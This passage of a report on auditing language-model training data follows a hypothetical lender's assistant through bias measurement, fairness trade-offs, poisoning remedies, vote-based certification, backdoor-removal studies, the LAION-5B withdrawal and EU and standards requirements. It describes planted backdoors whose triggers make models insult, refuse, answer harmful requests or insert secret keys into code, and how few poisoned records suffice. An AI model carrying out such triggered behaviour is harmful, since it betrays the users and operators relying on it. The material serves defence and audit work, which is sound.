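Model-written records need the same checks as human-written ones. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had models write short statements about described scenes, to match a human-written dataset. The words most closely associated with "man" included "firearm" and "cigar" in GPT-4's statements, and "gun" and "cowboy" in the human ones. Replacing people with a model would have kept the stereotype.

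### Why the data do not settle how the model behaves

Audits that measured both the data and the model found that bias in the data partly predicts bias in the model. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and calculated how often each appeared in captions of pictures showing only women or only men. They then measured the gender associations of the same words in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A linear fit explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which were trained on a related collection. Some words leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the model. The figures describe a correlation across words, so correcting the captions would not necessarily remove 60% to 70% of the bias. The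 equivalent test for race was inconclusive because too few words appeared with people who were not White.

Fine-tuning data can be a much poorer guide. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published the data and the version of the model from each training stage. In its roughly 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning records, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, but mentions of the 15 occupations studied were mostly male.

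The researchers then asked each version of the model for short life stories of people in those occupations, without specifying gender. A second model identified the character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories. Compared with the original model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the original model's characters had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean about 76% were women. The fine-tuned model made women more common than they are in the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and its carpenters remained overwhelmingly male.

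The model leaned towards women, although its training data had nearly equal numbers of words for each gender and the data's mentions of occupations were mostly male. The audit counted words and mentions, so the cause may be something it did not count. The researchers also had to phrase the request differently for the original model, which cannot follow instructions, so part of the first jump may come from the wording. They did not audit the data for the two later stages.

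Balanced data can produce a biased model in several ways. Data that is balanced on one measure can be skewed on another. If the lender copied its second-language refund records until both groups had 4,000, the approval rates in the data would still be 60% and 45%. A model can also exaggerate a small difference when it chooses words. Developers often set a "temperature" below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.2, a model that has learned a 60% chance of "she" after "the nurse said" will write "she" about 88% of the time.

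The skew can also come from the starting model. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned several models on Bengali datasets labelled for positive or negative feeling. Some datasets biased every model in the same direction, such as towards Bangladeshis or Indians, but with others the direction depended on the starting model. Auditors who find a skew in the lender's assistant should therefore ask the starting model the same questions.

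These tests need more than one wording of each question. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied how often models repeat one answer when many would do. For example, OLMo 3 chose "Monarch" every time it was asked for a random popular butterfly. They asked 4,442 such questions 30 times each, then put each question into 30 everyday situations. They scored the depth of each bias by multiplying the share of direct answers that matched the favourite by the share that still matched it in the new situations. On average, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted in the new situations. In OLMo 3, most of these deeper biases were already present after pretraining. Further fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and the shallower ones by 10.3. The researchers could trace only a small fraction of the biased answers to a particular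 training record, so an auditor may confirm a bias without finding any specific data to delete.

### Bias from cleaning

Auditors can introduce bias when they remove bad records. One example is C4, a large collection of web text whose makers deleted pages that contained a word from a blocklist. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that this filter reduced the number of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. A list of sexual words will also remove pages about sexual health or gay rights.

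Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of a 2024 web crawl, each of about 100,000 documents. They identified the people named in each document and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. Four of the filters removed these percentages of mentions:

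| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| A classifier for toxic language | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed so few that women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality filter raised their share to 24.7%. Some of the loss was intentional, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women the harm filters removed. The study covers only people well known enough to have an entry in a public database, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat ordinary writers.

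A quality filter also can't replace a safety filter. The Wikipedia-based quality filter removed 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

The lender's cleaning can also bias the data. Suppose its filters for poisoned records deleted 200 of the fluent writers' refund requests (5%) and 120 of the second-language writers' (12%). If staff had approved 90 of those 120, the second-language writers' approval rate in the remaining data would fall from 45% to 41%. The auditors should therefore calculate every bias measure before and after cleaning, using the list of deleted records from the earlier steps.

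### Which measure of fairness

People who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether the assistant is fair. Some think it should approve refunds for the same share of customers in each group. Others think it should have the same error rates for each group, so that customers entitled to a refund are equally likely to get one. Still others think an approval should be equally likely to be correct whichever group the customer belongs to.

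These goals conflict. Suppose a careful review finds that 60% of fluent writers and 50% of second-language writers were entitled to refunds, and that the assistant approves 80% of entitled requests and 20% of the rest in both groups. Its error rates are equal, but it approves 56% of fluent writers (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 50% of second-language writers. About 86% of its approvals are correct for fluent writers and 80% for second-language writers. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse more entitled fluent writers or approve more second-language writers who were not entitled. As long as the groups differ in the share of people entitled and the assistant makes mistakes, no adjustment can equalise the error rates, the approval rates and the share of approvals that are correct.

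Much of the argument depends on how far people trust the record of who was entitled. If staff judged entitlement unfairly, equal error rates measured against their decisions would reproduce the unfairness. People who distrust the record therefore tend to prefer equal approval rates, while those who trust it object that equal rates would ignore real differences between cases. The lender can narrow the dispute by having new reviewers decide a few hundred old requests without seeing how the customer wrote. It still has to choose a measure, and that choice belongs with the pass marks it wrote down at the start. Who chooses is a matter of accountability within the firm.

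### Whether to collect sensitive attributes

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to each. But a list of customers' ethnicity or religion can leak, and staff could misuse it, so some people prefer not to keep one. The law may also limit what a firm can collect, even for a fairness test.

Software can guess customers' groups without asking them, but its errors tend to make the gap look smaller. If a classifier misclassified a random 10% of each group of refund writers, the group it labeled "second-language" would contain 900 second-language and 400 fluent writers. The measured approval rates would be about 50% and 60%, a gap of 10 points instead of the true 15. The ratio of the two rates would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, and the lender would appear to pass the four-fifths rule.

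Girrbach and colleagues, who guessed people's attributes on a huge scale, recommend that future image collections let people describe themselves where possible. They release the gender and race labels from their study only on request. The lender could invite a sample of customers to volunteer the information and keep it from the staff who decide refunds. People who distrust the firm may decline, so the sample could also be skewed.

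### Political neutrality

Neutrality can mean refusing to discuss politics, giving each side equal space, reflecting public opinion, or stating the best evidence whichever side it supports. These definitions lead to different answers to the same question. If 70% of the public supported a cap on loan interest, an assistant that reflected public opinion would lean towards the cap, while one that gave each side equal space would not.

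Raters can penalize a response for withholding an opinion. In Movva and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, declining to express any opinion lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, while asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8. A neutral, formal tone raised it by 9, and giving substantive information about abortion raised it by 11. Another group of raters might have different preferences.

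The lender's auditors can test for consistency without settling the definition. They write pairs of questions that differ only in political direction, such as requests for the case for and against an interest cap, and compare how often the assistant refuses, how long its answers are and how many factual errors they contain. An assistant could treat both sides alike and still get facts wrong, so someone has to check accuracy separately.

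### When deliberate skewing is poisoning

Developers often skew data on purpose. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels to change how a model behaves, and the lender might add second-language records for the same reason. Taken literally, the definition of data poisoning as deliberately altering records to change a model's behaviour would cover both.

Correcting bias differs from poisoning in whether the people responsible for the dataset know of the change and have agreed to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners equate poisoned data with maliciously modified data. A data scientist who adds 1,000 records to correct a gap, signs the change and logs the reason has not poisoned the data, even if the correction turns out to be a mistake. A vendor worker who secretly marks answers as better when they recommend a particular loan has poisoned it, as has an employee who is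 allowed to edit the file but hides the purpose of the edit.

Raters who honestly prefer one political view add bias to the data. If a group of them secretly agreed to mark every answer in the same direction, they would be poisoning the data. Both cases could produce identical labels, so to tell them apart, auditors would have to look for messages between the raters or ratings that suddenly changed on the same day.

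A firm can also skew its own data against a group of customers with its managers' knowledge. The customers suffer the same harm as they would from poisoning, although that term doesn't apply because nobody has attacked the firm. The dataset should fail the audit for bias, even if a signed log entry records the change.

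## Acting on the findings

Suppose the lender's audit has three findings. A reviewer has confirmed that one of worker 17's records is poisoned. The static analyser has found 240 insecure database queries. Among writers with receipts, second-language writers got refunds less often than fluent ones. For each finding, the auditors choose a remedy and write down in advance what result would show that it had worked.

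### Choosing a remedy

Staff quarantine the suspect records first because they can reverse this step. They move all 12,000 vendor records to storage that training jobs cannot read, as the lender's plan requires. Training has to wait or go ahead without 24% of the data. Staff check the quarantine by confirming that no hash of a quarantined record appears in the training file.

Removing bad records is quick, but auditors have to remove nearly all of them. The lender planted 100 poisoned records as a test, and its checks found 35. If worker 17 wrote 250 poisoned records and the auditors deleted only those they recognised, at that rate about 160 would remain, more than enough for the German-reply attack. Deleting all 300 of worker 17's records would remove just 0.6% of the dataset.

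Correcting records suits the refund decisions better than adding new ones. Staff refused 200 of the 500 second-language requests with receipts. If new reviewers find that 50 of those refusals were wrong and correct them, the approval rate rises from 60% to 70%, the same as for fluent writers. Reaching 70% by adding approved requests would take about 167 new records and leave the 50 wrong decisions in the data. The reviewers should correct only real mistakes, even if the gap does not close, or the model will learn to approve invalid requests.

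Luo and colleagues found that rewriting answers can also change a model more than deleting records. They used many wordings so that the model would not learn one stock phrase. In some models a large early effect faded as training continued, so the lender should measure the result at the end of training.

Adding better data works well for filling gaps, such as the missing questions from customers who prefer the telephone, but less well against poisoning. OWASP suggests adding good records to outnumber the poisoned ones, and warns that the model may then lose what it learned from rare but legitimate cases. The added records may also do little, because an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned records whether the dataset is large or small.

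The lender can also lower the learning rate and train on the vendor's records first. Both changes weakened the attacks in Souly and colleagues' tests. They take little effort, but the model may learn its task less well, and some backdoors survive later training on clean data.

These changes don't repair a model that has already trained on the bad records. Fine-tuning on 50,000 records usually takes hours, so the lender can fine-tune the original model again. The auditors then repeat the test that exposed the fault, using new questions, and compare the result with that of a control model trained without a random set of records instead, as in the OLMo 2 repair.

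Accepting a fault is sometimes reasonable. An engineer would need about 18 working days to read the 4,300 more records required to find the 160 or so insecure queries that the analyser missed. The lender could instead run the analyser on every query the assistant writes and restrict what the assistant's database account can reach. Anyone who accepts a fault should record its estimated size, the safeguards and a date for reconsidering the decision. Working passwords, malicious files and uninvestigated attacks are too dangerous to accept.

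### Investigating an attack, discussing a bias

Once worker 17's record is found, security staff make read-only copies of the vendor's original delivery, the merged dataset, the trained models and the access logs. They hash each copy and note everyone who handles it. The logs are the most urgent because many systems overwrite them after a few weeks. Few people should know about the investigation at this stage, since an attacker who hears of it could destroy evidence or plant records elsewhere.

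Staff also list every model trained on the vendor's records, because deleting the records does not change those models. The list includes earlier versions of the assistant, models that other teams built from the same delivery, and any model trained on the assistant's answers. Compiling it takes minutes if the lender kept a bill of materials for each system. Each listed model stays out of service or under restrictions until someone has tested it.

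A bias finding calls for consulting the affected customers, who may know things that the records leave out. Second-language writers could explain why fewer of them had receipts, and they can also judge a proposed repair. Staff who invent 167 "second-language" requests may write caricatures, and some customers may not want the lender to record how well they write English. The lender could pay about a dozen of these customers to review the figures and the new records before retraining. They would not represent every customer, but they may notice mistakes that the staff would miss.

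If the gap could be the work of an attacker, staff should copy the evidence before the discussion starts.

### Voting among models trained on separate parts

Some training methods tolerate a limited amount of undetected poison. Partition aggregation splits the data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each record to a part by its hash, so inserting or deleting one record affects only one part and therefore at most one vote.

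Suppose the lender splits its 50,000 records into 50 parts of about 1,000, and the 50 models vote on a refund request. If 36 vote to refuse and 14 to approve, the margin is 22. Each model that an attacker turns from "refuse" to "approve" reduces the margin by two. After ten such changes the vote is 26 to 24 and the answer is still "refuse". An eleventh makes it 25 to 25. In general, the answer is safe from

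⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

inserted or deleted records, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here that is 10 or 11. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The guarantee makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

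Each model sees only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy. When Levine and Feizi split the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 into 50 parts, they could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would withstand nine changes to the training data, but only 70% of the answers were correct. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56%.

The guarantee would also fail against 250 poisoned records, because they would reach nearly all of the lender's 50 parts. In practice the result of the vote might still not change, since each part would contain only about five poisoned records. The lender could also assign parts by author, so that all of worker 17's records went into one part and could change only one vote.

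Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the method to language models. They split 50,000 records into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part to choose the right software tool for a request. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 records to force a different choice. Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request on it took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Matching the original speed would require many processors running in parallel.

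Voting is harder with free text than with a choice from a list, because models word the same answer differently and votes on whole answers scatter. The models can vote on one token at a time, but then each has to wait for the others, and one changed token affects everything after it. In tests with preference data split into 20 parts, Ghitu and Wicker's best method could guarantee only about the first token of an answer, on average, against nine changed records. Voting worked much better against an actual attack than the guarantee implies. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model and at most 6% of the time on the 20-model vote.

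The lender could use voting for a narrow decision such as a refund, but it would be too slow for conversation. It would also not protect against a backdoor in the starting model, because all 50 copies would inherit it.

### Removing a backdoor after training

If the starting model has a backdoor, retraining on clean records may not remove it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors, one at a time, in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. The triggers worked at least 99% of the time on average. After further fine-tuning on clean records, they still worked 69% of the time in one model and 65% in the other.

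A defender who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary questions and train the model to answer them normally. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this almost eliminated backdoors that produced a fixed insult or refusal, but a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84% to 92% of the time.

Their own method edits the weights without training. It averages the model's activations with and without the trigger, and the difference gives a direction *b*, scaled to length one. If *W* is a matrix of weights through which a layer writes its output, the simplest edit is

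*W*′ = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*),

after which the layer can no longer write anything along *b*. In one test, this edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because *b* overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. An adjusted edit that protects four refusal directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. Across all six backdoors, the adjusted edit cut the average success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other. It eliminated the code backdoor.

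The lender may not know the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) weakened a hidden backdoor without knowing its trigger, by planting a second backdoor with a trigger they chose and then training the model to ignore that trigger. The hidden backdoor made models answer harmful requests. Its success rate fell from between 55% and 93% to 7% or less in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Pruning, a simpler remedy that involved setting the smallest half of the fine-tuned weights to zero, left the success rate at 71% or more in one of these models.

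The dummy backdoor needs the same aim as the hidden one. When Iwahana and colleagues planted one that produced insults, it did not reliably remove a hidden one that produced harmful answers. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled others, but backdoors that printed a fixed sentence mostly survived.

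The lender would do better to switch to a starting model it has more reason to trust. If it must repair its current model, the auditors should test the repaired version with triggers, ordinary questions and harmful requests, since a repair can worsen the model's responses to any of the three. Removing one backdoor is no evidence that the model had no others.

### The withdrawal and repair of LAION-5B

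LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion image links, went through most of these steps in public. The Stanford report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported suspected child sexual abuse images in the collection. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It had learned of the report from the press a day earlier and complained that researchers should tell the affected organisation first. Dataset distributors could make that easier by publishing an address for such reports.

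The repair took eight months. LAION compared the lists from Thiel and the child-protection organisations with image hashes it had computed in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning. It could therefore remove 2,236 suspect links without opening them. Many of the links were probably dead by then. During the repair, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed those too.

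The cleaned version, which LAION released on 30 August 2024, also leaves out about 65 million entries that its filters flagged as suspicious. People with an old copy can delete any entries that are missing from the new one. The removed entries do not give anyone a list of illegal images, because the few bad links are mixed in with millions of harmless ones.

Models trained on parts of the old LAION-5B, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, were harder to deal with. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing such models where feasible, and the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

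### The audit report

The audit report should let someone who was not involved repeat the work and challenge the decision. The lender's might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and model | Dataset version 1.1, 49,700 records, with its hash; the starting model and training settings |
| Scope | Sources, threat model and pass marks, with the date the lender fixed them |
| Omissions | Nobody could inspect the starting model's training data |
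| Checks | Each tool and its version; reviewers and filters found 35 of 100 planted records |
| Findings | One confirmed poisoned record from worker 17, with the location of the evidence |
| Remedies | 300 records removed, 240 queries rewritten, 50 refund decisions corrected, and the test results before and after |
| Bias | Approval rates by group before and after cleaning, and what customers said about them |
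| Accepted risks | About 160 insecure queries, the safeguards, and a review date in six months |
| Decision | Approved for training or refused, with the name of the person who signed |

Few people should see the detailed version of the findings, because an attacker could use its list of undetected test records to design poisoned data that passes the same checks.

A report covers one version of the data and one way of training on it. OWASP recommends updating provenance records when a team adds a dataset, releases a major model version, changes the model's design or updates critical software. The lender should also reopen the audit after these events:

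| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new source | Every check on the new records, then the duplicate search, trial training and bias measures on the merged data |
| Retraining with another starting model or learning rate | The tests of the trained model, since the same records can have a stronger effect |
| A security incident at the vendor | Hash comparisons for the affected dates, and the list of models trained on those records |
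| User feedback added to training | The threat model, because any customer can now write training data, and then the checks on every batch |

User feedback also needs a limit on how many records each customer can contribute. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 50 accounts to insert 250 records.

Small additions are easy to overlook. If the lender adds 100 feedback records a week and audits only batches of more than 1,000, an attacker could supply 250 poisoned records in three weeks without triggering a new audit. The threshold should therefore apply to the total number of records added since the last audit.

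## What laws and standards require

Few binding rules require an organisation to search its training data for poisoning. The most specific one, in the EU's AI Act, does not apply until December 2027. Most other texts on the subject are voluntary.

### Data duties in the EU AI Act

The 2024 AI Act puts its main data duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, pricing health insurance and judging people's creditworthiness. The lender's assistant answers questions about loans, so it is probably not high-risk. If the lender used it to score applicants, the lender would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though another company built the starting model.

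Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data quality and bias. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's non-binding summary of the article leaves out "to the best extent possible", so a reader of the summary alone might think that one wrong answer among 50,000 breaks the law. A provider can meet the standard with a combination of datasets. For example, a lender can use a public collection that leaves out older borrowers if its own transcripts make up for the gap.

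The provider's procedures must cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it and, for personal data, why the organisation first collected it. The lender collected its transcripts to answer customers' enquiries, so it should add that purpose to its provenance record. The provider must also look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and take measures against them. The duty to look for biases applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they would if the lender trained next year's model on this year's automated refusals.

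The EU AI Act covers poisoning in Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and does not mention it in Article 10. The European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data and of pre-trained components. A provider therefore has to consider the model it starts from as well as its own training data. The article sets no detection rate or sample size, so providers have to choose their own.

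Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a quality management system with written procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and filtering data. Point (m) also requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". This is the closest the Act comes to dividing the work inside a firm, and it lets the provider decide what the framework contains. A regulated financial institution can meet most of Article 17, including point (m), by following existing EU rules on internal governance in financial services. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

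None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so firms should not expect more time if the standards are late again.

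Systems already in use on those dates stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A private lender that released a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could keep using it without examining its data under Article 10. Providers that breach the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

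Some high-risk systems also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Those that meet the conditions in its Article 12 count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 regulation added a matching paragraph to the AI Act.

### Sensitive data for bias checks

A new Article 4a, already in force, lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. Before July 2026 the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The permission now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models, so the lender could rely on it for its customer assistant. Article 4a does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

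The processing must be "strictly necessary". European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that limit, according to the National Law Review. An organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
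- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The lender's test with rewritten refund requests uses no sensitive data, so the lender would have to explain why that test was not enough. The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out sending customers' ethnicity to an outside auditor, so the lender's own staff would have to do this part of the work. Under the deletion rule, the lender could keep the approval rate for each group but not the list of its members. If it changed its starting model a year later and wanted to repeat the comparison, it would probably have to ask customers for their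 ethnicity again.

### Information about the starting model

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and that other firms build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Models on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025). The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

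The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the template asks for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's aim as increasing transparency and helping people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The lender's auditors can use the summary to fill in part of the starting model's provenance. They will learn little about poisoning from it, because 250 malicious documents could come from a site too small to make the list.

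The lender is unlikely to have to publish its own summary. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 50,000 records takes a tiny fraction of that.

From December 2027, Article 25 will require providers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their models, tools and services to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the lender scored applicants, it could use this agreement to ask the model's developer how it had filtered the training data. The requirement may also cover the annotation vendor, as a supplier of services.

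### European standards for the AI Act

The Act leaves the technical details to voluntary European standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators assume that providers that follow it meet the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"), as the law firm CMS explains.

The standard for Article 17, EN 18286, came out in 2026. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a 2025 draft made top management responsible and required defined roles throughout the organisation. The standards for cybersecurity and bias were still in development when Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed them.

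The European standards committees have split the auditing of training data across several documents. DIN's draft *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* covers whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. Its June 2026 draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* covers the attacks in Article 15 of the EU AI Act and gives criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. A third draft covers bias. In June 2025, Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlined a dataset standard that left poisoning to the cybersecurity standard and the correction of bias to the bias standard. A data science team could therefore follow the dataset standard completely and never search for poisoned records.

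### Security standards

The most detailed security standard on training data is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technologies. It builds on a voluntary code of practice from the British government, which planned to update the code to match, according to Wired-Gov. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated EU law. The standard is voluntary, like the agencies' guidance of May 2025 and March 2026, but an organisation that claims to conform must meet the requirements marked "shall". Provisions marked "should" are recommendations.

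ETSI defines three main roles: developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who put it into use and maintain it; and data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of the data. A data custodian can be a business or an individual, and one system can have several. In the lender's case, the vendor is the custodian of its records until delivery, and whoever maintains the public dataset is the custodian of that data. The lender is the custodian of its own transcripts and the merged file, the developer because it adapts a model, and the system operator because it runs the assistant.

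Several of the standard's requirements match steps in the lender's audit:

- Developers and system operators analyse threats, and their threat models should include data poisoning.
- All three roles check and clean the data they have access to, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback.
- Developers keep training data that is not public in separate environments with limited access.
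- Developers document where they obtained public data, at least by source, web address and time, so that they can check later whether a reported attack reached them.
- Developers and system operators rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

The fourth requirement is based on the assumption that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them, and it has no requirements on bias.

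NIST has worked on two voluntary texts. In August 2025 it proposed control overlays, which are selections from its catalogue of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI such as fine-tuning a model. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Under that framework, an organisation's leaders are accountable for cybersecurity risk and should assign roles. Neither text was designed to check for social bias.

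The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, first published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix lists 243 controls, which address data poisoning among other threats. For each control, it indicates which parties are responsible, such as the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that builds the application or the customer. The lender could use it to check that its contracts assign every control to a party. It would still need to name a person responsible for each control that falls to the lender.

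### Management standards and independent review

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, and an organisation can hire an outside body to certify that it meets the standard. Top management must assign responsibilities and tell people what they are. The standard's controls cover the quality, provenance and preparation of data, and the effects of AI systems on individuals and groups. A certificate shows that an assessor has examined the organisation's procedures for these matters, but not that a particular dataset is free of poisoned records.

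None of these texts requires the person who approves a dataset to be independent of the people who built it. American bank regulators came closer in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk. They generally wanted people who neither developed nor used a model, and had no stake in the result, to check it. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a new version.

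The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by subject experts who have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. But the regulators now consider the rigour of a review more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A data scientist could therefore review the dataset of a colleague in the same department, provided the reviewer could stay objective and had the influence to stop a training run. The regulators still warn about conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between model developers and validators. They expect internal auditors to judge whether these reviews are rigorous, not to repeat them.

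The guidance also covers data that a bank buys from a vendor. Vendors may withhold their methods, but the regulators consider it sound practice for banks to understand how a product was designed and monitor its results.

Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, so it would not cover the lender's assistant. It would be relevant to an ordinary statistical credit-scoring model at a large bank. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also says that the regulators will soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

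### Duties of organisations and duties of teams

| Text | Force in December 2026 | What it asks about poisoning, bias and security | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Examine data for bias, gaps and errors; know its origin | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | Prevent, detect and respond to data and model poisoning and other attacks | Provider |
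| AI Act, Article 17 | Same dates | Written procedures for handling data | Provider, which defines the duties of managers and staff |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Applies now, as a permission | Safeguards for sensitive data in bias checks | The provider or user of the system |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Binding now; older models have until August 2027 | Public summary of training content | Provider of a general-purpose model |
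| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Threat models for poisoning, data checks, access limits; nothing on bias | Developer, system operator, data custodian |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary; proposal and preliminary draft from 2025 | Security of AI systems and their data | The organisation's leadership |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Data quality and provenance; effects on people | Top management |
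| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary | Security controls, including against poisoning | Divided among providers and customers |
| US bank guidance | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI | Quality and relevance of data | The bank, with sufficiently independent reviewers |

Most entries in the last column are organisations or their leaders. Even the data custodian, which sounds most like one person's job, may be a whole company. The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 require somebody to assign duties within the firm, but neither specifies whether security staff or data scientists should search for poisoned records.

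A firm can therefore write an accountability framework that looks complete but leaves no one responsible for reading the records. Suppose the lender makes its security chief responsible for "protecting data from attack" and its head of data science responsible for "data quality". The security chief could regard Worker 17's answers as a quality problem because they arrived through an approved delivery with matching hashes. The head of data science could regard them as a security problem because they were fluent and correctly formatted.

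## Dividing the responsibility between security staff and data scientists

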